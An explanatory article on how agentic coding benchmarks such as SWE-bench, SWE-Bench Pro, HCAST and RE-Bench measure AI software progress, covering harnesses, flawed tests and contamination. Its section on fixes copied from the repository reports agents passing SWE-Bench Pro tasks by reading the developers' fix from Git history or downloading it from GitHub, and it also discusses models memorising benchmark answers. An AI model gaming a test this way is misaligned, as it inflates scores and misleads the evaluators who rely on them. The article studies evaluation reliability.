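# Measuring AI software progress on agentic coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench, HCAST and RE-Bench

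## What does it mean to measure AI software progress on a coding benchmark?

AI software progress is the part of AI improvement that comes from better algorithms, training data and training methods rather than from more computing power. Researchers usually express it as the factor by which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls each year. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gives two examples in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026): the switch to the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, and the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Many papers use the older name "algorithmic progress", which Ho thinks is probably a misnomer because most of the gain might come from better data.

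Measuring AI software progress requires a way to measure ability. For coding, the options include three benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, which a model has to resolve by editing the project's code. HCAST, from the nonprofit METR, is a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning tasks that skilled people have also attempted while being timed. RE-Bench, also from METR, is a small set of open-ended machine-learning research problems on which models are compared with human experts.

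These benchmarks all score what a model can do. That score does not by itself measure software progress, though the two are easily confused.

### Rising capability and software progress

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, shows that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. It also shows that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The 14 points therefore reflect both better software and more training computation, so treating the whole gain as software progress would overstate how fast software is improving.

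In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate software progress from growth in training compute. They placed 179 models on a common capability scale and found the frontier rising by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimate that software alone would have added about 0.3 units a year if training compute had stayed constant, which is a bit more than half of the rise. But their range for that estimate is 0.1 to 0.5, so software's share could be anywhere from under a fifth to around nine tenths.

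Individual models show the difference more clearly. Meta's Llama 3.1 family comes in several sizes, which Ho, Denain and colleagues treat as products of one training recipe. The models trained with more compute are more capable, and if the recipe is the same, none of that gap is software progress. By contrast, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding. If the estimate is right, software progress accounts for all of that gain and also made up for the reduction in compute.

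### Training compute and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, according to a rule of thumb in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). Parameters are a network's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments that text is split into. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

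The figure normally covers only the final training run, not the experiments before it. Epoch AI points out that it is still unclear, for example, whether a small model's total should include the training of a large model that wrote training text for it.

In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training covers everything after that, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a reward signal reinforces the good attempts. Code suits reinforcement learning well because a program can often check the code by running it. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models got a hundred times more compute in pre-training than in post-training.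 Developers then found ways to scale up post-training productively. A training compute figure should include both stages, though outsiders seldom know how much compute recent models used in post-training.

Effective compute combines hardware and software in one number by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gain from software since some reference date. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model that reaches a certain score, and a year later better methods reach the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fourfold efficiency gain. If the developer uses the full 10²⁵ FLOP again, the new model is as capable as one trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP under the old methods. If the developer instead uses five times as much compute with the new methods, effective compute rises twentyfold. Someone who sees only the better score cannot tell whether software contributed a factor of four and compute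 a factor of five, or software a factor of two and compute a factor of ten.

Ho draws this as a graph with training compute on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. Better software moves the line to the left. The horizontal gap between the old and new lines shows how much less compute is needed to reach a given capability, which is software progress in the strict sense. The vertical gap shows how much more capability a given amount of compute produces. The 0.3 units a year mentioned above is a vertical gap.

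The lines in the drawing are parallel only if a new method gives the same efficiency gain at every scale. Ho thinks it plausible that a method could help large training runs more than small ones, in which case no single figure would describe the gain. Distillation is also hard to describe with a single figure. It trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which makes an existing level of capability much cheaper to reach but does little for a developer who wants to go beyond the best model there is, whereas a bigger budget would help with both.

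People want to estimate the rate of software progress mostly for what it implies about the next few years. Forecasters need to know how much of the trend would continue if growth in compute slowed. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete), though this rests on an assumption that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call contestable. The rate of software progress also affects how soon other developers can catch up with the leaders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. If that amount falls fast, many developers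 will soon be able to afford capabilities, including dangerous ones, that only the richest labs can afford this year. Software progress also matters for whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement without more chips. Ho thinks this depends a good deal on whether research effort alone can yield software progress, or whether most gains arrive only with larger training runs. Ho leans toward the second answer, but thinks there is plenty of room for disagreement.

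### From prompt to score

Estimating software progress from existing models requires a capability score, a release date and a training compute figure for each model. If two models reach the same score a year apart, the first trained with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second with 2 × 10²⁴, then a crude estimate is that the compute needed to reach that score falls fourfold a year. Without the compute figures, which are often missing, we can measure only a trend in capability. Even that is hard to measure over a long period, because most benchmarks become too easy too soon.

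A coding benchmark supplies only the score. The meaning of that score depends on how the test produces it, and coding benchmarks produce scores very differently from the question-and-answer tests that came before them.

In a static benchmark, the model answers fixed questions without acting on an environment. A well-known example is MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. In one mathematics question with made-up units, four daps equal seven yaps, five yaps equal three baps, and the model must find how many daps equal 42 baps. The options, A to D, are 28, 21, 40 and 30. The prompt contains a line announcing multiple-choice questions on the subject, up to five solved examples, the question with its options, and the word "Answer". The model assigns a probability to each of the four letters, and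 the most probable letter counts as its answer. Since 42 baps are 70 yaps, or 40 daps, only C earns the point. The final score is the percentage of questions the model gets right.

Newer static tests usually let the model reason at length before a short program extracts the final letter of its answer. Evaluators word their prompts differently, but this matters little for recent models. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports average scores between 74% and 80% for one OpenAI model on GPQA-Diamond under various prompts and settings. The test has only 198 questions, so that spread could be chance.

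In an agentic benchmark, the model works through many steps with tools, such as a terminal and a copy of a code repository, before its result is scored. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 tasks. In one of them, a user of Sphinx, a program that generates documentation, had reported that it did not properly format a heading called "Other Parameters" when a certain configuration setting was on. The model is given that report and has to change the Sphinx code to fix the problem.

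Jimenez and colleagues did not yet use agents. They gave their own model, SWE-Llama, the report and the full text of the files that the real fix had changed, about 1,500 lines in total, and the model wrote its correction in a single response. Used this way, even SWE-bench is close to a static test with a longer question and answer.

An agent is given less information at the start, but it can run commands and see the results. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the model writes a short thought and one command at each step. The system runs the command and adds the output to the model's next prompt. Given the Sphinx report, an agent would probably search the repository for the function that handles the heading and open the file, which SWE-agent displays at most 100 lines at a time. It would then replace a few lines and run some tests, or a small script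 it wrote, to check whether the output looks right. If an edit breaks the syntax, SWE-agent discards it and shows the model the error. The loop continues until the model submits its changes or reaches a limit.

The scoring is the same either way. The evaluator applies the model's changes to a snapshot of the repository and runs two groups of tests: those that failed before the real fix and passed after it, and those that passed both before and after. Every test must pass, so a partial repair counts the same as no repair, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. SWE-Llama's attempt at the Sphinx bug failed this way. The model edited the right function, but its version behaved as if the configuration setting were always on. It failed a test that ran with the setting off, so the task was scored as unresolved. An agent could have run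 a similar test before submitting its work.

The program that runs this loop around the model is called the harness, or scaffold. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can carry out post-training themselves, the harness gives the model its tools, manages the loop, handles permissions and compresses the record of earlier steps. Claude Code and Codex CLI, which many programmers use at work, are harnesses. The SWE-bench website also compares models that all run in the same deliberately simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models.

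A loop also needs a stopping point, such as a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write while it attempts a task. Each step uses up some of the budget, partly because the model has to reread what has happened so far. Some evaluators set the limit in money. Yang and colleagues allowed $4 per task, and when a run went over, their system submitted whatever edits the model had made. A dollar limit loosens as prices fall, because the same $4 pays for more text.

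This makes it harder to pair a score with a training compute figure, because training compute is a property of the model alone, while an agentic score also depends on the harness and the budget. GPT-4 Turbo resolved 1.31% of SWE-bench when it wrote each fix in one go, from files that a search program had picked. Inside the SWE-agent harness it resolved 12.47%, at about twelve times the cost. Yang and colleagues had not retrained the model, so both scores have the same training compute behind them, and none of the more than ninefold increase came from better training data or methods. An analyst who compares an old model's one-shot score with a new model's agentic score will still count such an increase as software progress.

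## What does SWE-bench test, and can its scores still be trusted?

A SWE-bench score depends on the model's ability and the harness, but also on whether the tests are fair and whether the model was trained on the answers. Audits in 2026 found serious problems with both the tests and the training exposure, and most of these problems result from how researchers build the tasks.

### From bug report to task

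GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Users report bugs in issues, and developers propose fixes in pull requests, often with new tests. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They ran the new tests with and without each fix, and discarded a pull request if no test went from failing to passing or if the software would not install. That left the 2,294 tasks of the original SWE-bench.

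OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a formula, crashed on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)". The developers fixed the function and added a test that checks that it returns 2x/(x − 1) for the same input. A solution has to pass this test, which the model never sees, without breaking the existing ones.

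The SymPy task works well because the report and the test require the same behavior. The two don't always match, because developers write tests to confirm their own fix and have no reason to allow for other people's. In a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user had noticed that a function ignored a setting called `copy` and asked whether they were missing something. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which support will end. They settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model cannot see.

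### Verified and Pro

To remove tasks like the scikit-learn one, OpenAI had 93 Python developers review a random sample of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI excluded it if any of them reported a serious problem with its description or tests. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions, and OpenAI excluded 68.3% overall. It chose 500 of the remaining tasks and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of these tasks, compared with 16% of the original set. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which is what we would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

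Most tasks in Verified are small repairs. The reviewers estimated that an experienced developer would need less than 15 minutes for 196 of the tasks and more than an hour for only 45. Many of the tasks also come from one project, Django, a framework for building websites. The programmer Simon Willison counts 231 tasks from Django and 75 from SymPy, but only one from Flask, another web framework.

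Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, built a harder successor to SWE-bench. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Scale AI published 731 of the tasks, held back 858, and kept another 276 private, which came from code it had bought from startups. The developers' own fixes average 107 changed lines across about four files, compared with 33 lines in fewer than two files for the original SWE-bench.

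Deng and colleagues also tried to limit contamination, a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training. They took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms. They expected AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons. To make the tests fairer, they added a list of requirements to each task and, where necessary, the names of the functions the tests call. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

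The table shows how far scores have risen on each set. The early scores for SWE-bench and Verified come from the publications that introduced those sets. The June 2026 scores come from a table R&D World (2026) compiled from developers' own documents.

| Set | Tasks | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SWE-bench | 2,294 | 1.96% (Claude 2, October 2023) | 20% (best agent, August 2024) |
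| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 33.2% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 95.5% (Anthropic's Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks | 731 | 23.3% (GPT-5, September 2025) | 80.3% (Mythos 5, June 2026) |

### Correct fixes that fail

The best SWE-bench Verified score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they found.

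The audit found that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person or model. Of all 138 tasks, 35.5% had tests that required particular implementation details, 18.8% had tests that checked for behaviour the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other flaws.

One of the overly strict tests belongs to a task from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user wanted Pylint's diagram tool to show the types declared in the code. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the user's report doesn't mention, and their test file imports that function by name. A model can produce correct diagrams and still fail, because without a function of that name the test file stops with an import error before it checks anything.

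A SymPy task shows the other common problem. The developers fixed three bugs in one pull request, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calculates that 59.4% of 138 tasks is about 82, or 16.4% of Verified. If no fair solution can pass those 82 and the other 418 tasks are sound, the highest fair score is 83.6%. The best score at the time, 80.9%, was only 2.7 points, or about 14 tasks, below that. Slow progress between 75% and 81% was therefore weak evidence that models had stopped getting better at coding.

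The 83.6% is only a rough limit. Some of the flawed tasks are very difficult but not impossible, and a model might guess the name `get_annotation`. OpenAI also did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, and some of their tests may be too easy to pass.

Later work suggests that overly strict tests are more common than the 82 tasks imply. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two AI models read each task's description and tests and judge whether the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. On tasks that people had already assessed, the two models together caught 89% of the overly strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. They flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks. The 30 best systems on the public leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest.

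The judges might flag tests more often on harder tasks, so Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the flagged tests and reran 2,186 fixes that had failed them. Of these, 61% passed the looser tests. Counting all of those as correct would raise a system's score by up to 12 points. This is an upper bound, because loosening a test also lets some wrong fixes through. When Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the fixes that had failed those tests passed.

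### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 of the tasks its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, from Django, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Django's release notes list this change, so it could have been in the model's training data even if the benchmark was not. But this information about a later version of Django let the model pass a test that a good programmer without it would probably have failed.

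OpenAI then looked for signs that models already knew the tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests. GPT-5 then questioned GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Another model rated how much each answer revealed about the task. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in its questions.

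All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, wrote out details from the task's description and the exact change to a pattern that Django uses to check usernames. Claude repeated a comment from the code exactly. OpenAI concluded that every model it tested had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training.

The examples prove exposure, but OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model remembered or how many points this added to its score. A model that can recite a fix might also have been able to find it without remembering it. Memory matters most where the tests demand something that the description leaves out, as they do in the 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved, which are worth 6.2 points on SWE-bench Verified.

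OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended the public part of Pro instead. The same method had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had produced a complete fix word for word.

### Scores higher than the share of sound tasks

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months, when an audit led it to estimate that about 30% of Pro's public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes the audit. An automatic filter first marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined these tasks by reading the surrounding code and running tests, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the public set). Five software engineers also reviewed each suspicious task, and they counted 249 as broken (34.1%).

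Models can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks have tests that check too little and pass incomplete solutions, which raises the score. Other tasks count as broken because their tests are too strict and fail correct solutions, which lowers it. OpenAI notes that the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An independent auditor had warned about lenient tests the day after OpenAI recommended Pro. In a random sample of 100 Pro tasks, the most common problem was that the tests barely checked the requested change. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests still supply an email address. The auditor also found a task that requires a wrong answer. It comes from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, whose developers had accidentally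 made the condition "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later corrected the mistake, but the benchmark uses the earlier tests.

Lenient tests alone cannot explain the 80.3% score, which corresponds to about 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with other flaws. The same calculation with the agents' lower figures gives at least 26. Some of these tasks were probably hard but possible, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description asks for one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model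 can pass it only by going against its instructions.

Lenient tests are a problem on Verified as well. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to write additional tests for it, partly by inventing plausible but wrong fixes and looking for tests that would catch them. The stronger tests rejected about one in five of the fixes that had earned points for the top 30 systems (2,184 of 11,041). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place.

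Some of the new tests may be too strict. In Yu and colleagues' main example, a Django task asks for a change in how a program passes along a database password. Twenty-five fixes fail the new test because they don't convert non-text passwords, and it is debatable whether the task asked for that.

The two corrections to Verified are similar in size. Stronger tests lowered the scores of the top 30 systems by an average of 14.6 points, while Aggarwal and Hu's looser tests raised them by a median of 9. Both figures are uncertain, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out for any particular model. A project's maintainers also might not accept a fix that passes the tests.

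### Fixes copied from the repository

On SWE-bench Pro, some agents could look up the answer. Each task came with the project's complete history in Git, a system that records every change to the code, and that history included the later change that fixed the bug. In May 2026, VentureBeat reported that an audit by the data company Datacurve found that Claude models had passed tasks by reading that change. Datacurve makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, but others found the same problem. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), describes agents that searched the history or downloaded the corrected code. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub for its own tests, but warned that more capable models might find other ways to get the answer.

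Copying has also affected rankings. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that one leading model had copied the developers' fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks again. The other 114 account for almost 16 points of its score on the public set. The model might have failed some of them on a second attempt anyway, but chance is unlikely to explain most of the loss. In a separate repair of SWE-Bench Pro that the paper cites, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures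 into passes.

The 237 solutions that held up also show that agents could often have solved a task without the fix they copied, so copying inflates a score by less than the number of copied answers suggests. Copying is easier to prevent than memorisation, because an evaluator can cut off the network and delete the history before the test. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions don't address fixes a model saw in training.

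### What this does to a trend

Overly strict tests cap scores well below 100%. As models approach the cap, the trend flattens even if their ability keeps growing at the same pace. The benchmark saturates early, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. Lenient tests inflate scores, but if they helped every model equally, the differences between models would remain about right.

The rate of improvement in SWE-bench scores becomes unreliable when a flaw in the benchmark helps newer models more than older ones. For example, a capable agent with a terminal can copy a fix from the Git history, but the 2023 models that wrote each fix in a single response could not. Memorization may have a similar effect, since newer models' training data includes more of the fixes and more discussion of the benchmarks.

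If OpenAI's audit is right, a large part of the apparent acceleration in Verified scores in 2026 comes from flawed tasks, which its reviewers thought a good programmer would usually fail. The best score rose 6 points in the six months to February, when it stood at 80.9%, and then 14.6 points in four months, to 95.5% in June. A model that scores 95.5% must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed tasks, which account for 11.9 points of its score. If the February leader passed none of the flawed tasks, at least 11.9 of the 14.6 points gained since then came from them. If it passed 31, as GPT-5.2 did, the minimum is 5.7 points.

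The trend on Pro also has a weak starting point. GPT-5 scored the 23.3% at a medium reasoning setting, with at most 50 steps and $2 per task. At a high setting, it scored 25.9% under the same limits but 41.8% in the main results of Deng and colleagues. The best model in those results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 43.6%. The rise to 80.3% is 37 points from that score, compared with 57 points from 23.3%.

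These errors carry over into estimates of software progress. Suppose a developer trains two models with the same amount of compute, and only the second model's training data contains the fixes to some Verified tasks. If the second model scores higher as a result, the standard calculation counts the difference as software progress because compute stayed the same, even though the data improved only for passing this test.

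### Comparisons that still hold

Despite these flaws, the scores can separate models that are far apart. A system at 80% on Verified is almost certainly better at this kind of work than one at 33%, because no correction found so far comes close to that 47-point gap. The earliest results also show little sign of contamination. Jimenez and colleagues compared tasks from before and after 2023 and found similar scores for most models, such as 4.9% and 4.2% for Claude 2. But with scores that low, the comparison could easily have missed a small effect.

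The order near the top of the leaderboard means much less. Looser tests changed the rank of 28 of the top 30 systems on Verified, some by as many as ten places. Claude Opus 4.5 leads Gemini 3 Flash by 76.8% to 75.8% in results that Willison reproduces from a leaderboard that runs every model in the same harness. That is a difference of five tasks, and far more tasks than that have questionable tests.

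Dan and colleagues argue that a repaired version of Pro is still useful for models below the frontier. They corrected or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, though for many of these they changed only the files that run the tests. To check a rewritten task description, they had an engineer who had not seen the original solve the task from the new text alone. On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 87.2%. The gap is much wider on 51 especially hard tasks, where they score 98.0% and 52.9%, but Dan and colleagues picked those tasks partly because several models had failed them, which tends to spread the scores out. Even the hard tasks do not separate the four best systems.

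SWE-bench results are therefore most useful for measuring trends in the period when models were well below the cap, which for Verified was from 2024 to about mid-2025. Later scores still show that models improved, but not by how much.

Developers have kept reporting scores on both benchmarks. In R&D World's June 2026 table, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have scores on Verified and Pro, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a score only on Pro. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which introduces a model for scientific work, still used Pro in August, after OpenAI's audit, but changed the test environment so that agents could not find the answers in the Git history. The current version of Artificial Analysis' index, described in its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, includes neither benchmark.

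Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged, in footnotes to their scores, signs of memorisation. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on only the tasks that passed the audit. Outsiders cannot calculate that second score for OpenAI's two audits, because OpenAI has not published which tasks it found broken.

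## What do HCAST and RE-Bench test?

A SWE-bench score shows what share of the tasks a model solved, but not how much work those tasks would be for a person. SWE-bench Verified includes time estimates, but they can be far too low for someone new to a project. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) had skilled contractors attempt four tasks that reviewers had estimated at under 15 minutes, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The reviewers had assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code.

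METR built HCAST and RE-Bench around human attempts at the tasks. For HCAST, METR records how long people take to reach a set target, counting only successful attempts, while for RE-Bench it gives everyone eight hours and records how good the result is.

### HCAST: many tasks with a pass mark

HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) is a set of 189 tasks that David Rein and colleagues at METR introduced in 2025. Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, which take humans from 1 minute to 30 hours. One of the shortest is to find a simple fact from Wikipedia. A nine-minute task is to find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to write custom GPU code that makes a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

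Each task has instructions, starting files and a program that scores the result. METR wrote most of the tasks to resemble useful work rather than to be as hard as possible for current models. An agent can do all of them by typing commands in a terminal.

One task, which takes people about 56 minutes, is to write a Python script that converts data from one JSON format to another (JSON is a common text format for structured data). The instructions don't include the conversion rules, so the agent has to infer them from example files. It would probably open a few examples, guess a rule, write a script and compare its output with the examples, then revise the rule if they differ. After the agent submits the script, a program scores it.

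Agents often failed to check their work. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 on various tasks. In half of them, the model abandoned the task partway and submitted either nonsense or unchecked work. On the JSON task, unchecked work could be a script that works for the first example and breaks on the second.

The scoring program returns a number between 0 and 1, and many tasks allow only 0 or 1. For the others, METR sets a pass mark, the same target the human workers had to reach. If the pass mark for the trading program is the full thirtyfold speed-up, an agent that makes it 25 times faster fails, as does an agent that does nothing.

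### How METR timed people

The human workers were professionals in software, machine learning or security, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computer environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and paid bonuses for completing a task and for completing it faster than other people. Rein and colleagues collected 563 of these timed attempts, called human baselines, totaling more than 1,500 hours. Kwa, replying to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), said METR had spent over $150,000 on baselines.

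METR rates a task's length by the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the rating is two hours. It stays at two hours if a third person gives up after seven, because failed attempts don't count. For their HCAST tasks, Kwa and colleagues kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460.

The task-length ratings leave out failed attempts for several reasons. Some people lacked the right expertise, and others seemed to get bored or interrupted, so their failures are weak evidence of how hard a task is for a model. The bonuses also made it sensible to guess quickly or drop a hard task for one more likely to pay. But leaving out failures makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and the rating is based only on the successful ones.

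The essay by abstractapplic, a pseudonymous blogger who wrote one of the HCAST tasks, gives an extreme example. Attempts mostly ended at eight hours, so a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would get about the same rating as one that takes 1 to 100 hours, provided somebody finished each.

The workers' lack of context pushes the ratings the other way. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's code. One was an error caused by a missing folder, which took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81 minutes. On the issues both groups attempted, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

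The gap should be smaller for HCAST tasks, which need less background knowledge than those issues. Still, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or a freelancer, not for someone who knows the project. The ratings of very short tasks have another problem, which is that in recordings of tasks that took 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

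These biases don't cancel neatly, because missing context matters most for tasks that depend on an existing codebase, while ignoring failures matters most for long ones. The ratings are good enough to tell a ten-minute task from a five-hour one, but I would not rely much on the difference between five hours and eight.

 

### Success by task length

When HCAST came out, Rein and colleagues found that agents succeeded 70% to 80% of the time on tasks that take people less than an hour, and less than 20% of the time on tasks that take more than four hours. METR later used this decline in success on longer tasks to calculate a model's time horizon.

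The time a task takes people is only a rough guide to whether an agent can do it. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A success rate near 50% therefore comes partly from differences between tasks of similar length.

People also fail more often on longer tasks. METR's own contractors would have a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme.

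### RE-Bench: seven research problems with graded results

Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR introduced RE-Bench, short for Research Engineering Benchmark, in 2024. It has seven environments, each with a machine-learning problem, a starting point and a score to improve:

- Two are about speed. The agent has to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model, or write fast graphics-chip code for computing running totals.
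- Three are about predicting text. The agent repairs a model whose internal word table someone has scrambled, builds a model without using division or exponentiation, or uses small training runs to predict the best settings for a run at least 50 times larger.
- In the other two, the agent turns the small language model GPT-2 into a chatbot, or builds a harness that helps GPT-3.5 solve programming-contest problems in the language Rust.

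AI researchers do similar work on a larger scale, and some of it produces software progress. But faster code for a graphics chip may do the same number of arithmetic operations in less time, in which case it saves money without reducing training compute.

The environments use different units, so METR converts each raw score to a common scale. The starting solution gets 0 and a reference solution by an expert gets 1:

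normalised score = (raw score − starting score) ÷ (reference score − starting score)

For the fine-tuning script, the raw score is the natural logarithm of the running time. According to METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), the starting script takes 272 seconds, which gives a raw score of about 5.61, and the reference solution takes 94 seconds, which gives 4.54. An agent that cuts the time to 160 seconds gets a raw score of 5.08 and a normalised score of (5.08 − 5.61) ÷ (4.54 − 5.61), or about 0.5.

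Measured in seconds, the agent has closed 63% of the gap to the reference. Because the score uses a logarithm, equal proportional cuts in running time raise it by equal amounts, and each halving adds about 0.65. An agent that beats the reference scores above 1.

### People and agents on different time budgets

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. The experts scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The agents used models from 2024, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview.

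With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Scores for the longer time budgets are the best result from several separate attempts, so the experts' 32-hour score is the best of four eight-hour attempts.

The agents led at two hours because they could write and test solutions more than ten times as quickly as people. People probably needed much of that time to understand the code and get a first experiment running. After that, they could build on what they had learned, for example by replacing a failed approach with a better one.

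The agents of 2024 made less use of extra time. They did better when it was split into several short attempts, but they carried no lessons from one attempt to the next, so more attempts mainly gave them more chances to get lucky. Kwa and colleagues found a related weakness on their wider set of tasks. In 12 of its 31 failed runs, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work. This happened in only 2 of o1's 32 failed runs, so models were already getting better at changing course.

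Unlike the HCAST workers, the RE-Bench experts were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

### RE-Bench scores since then

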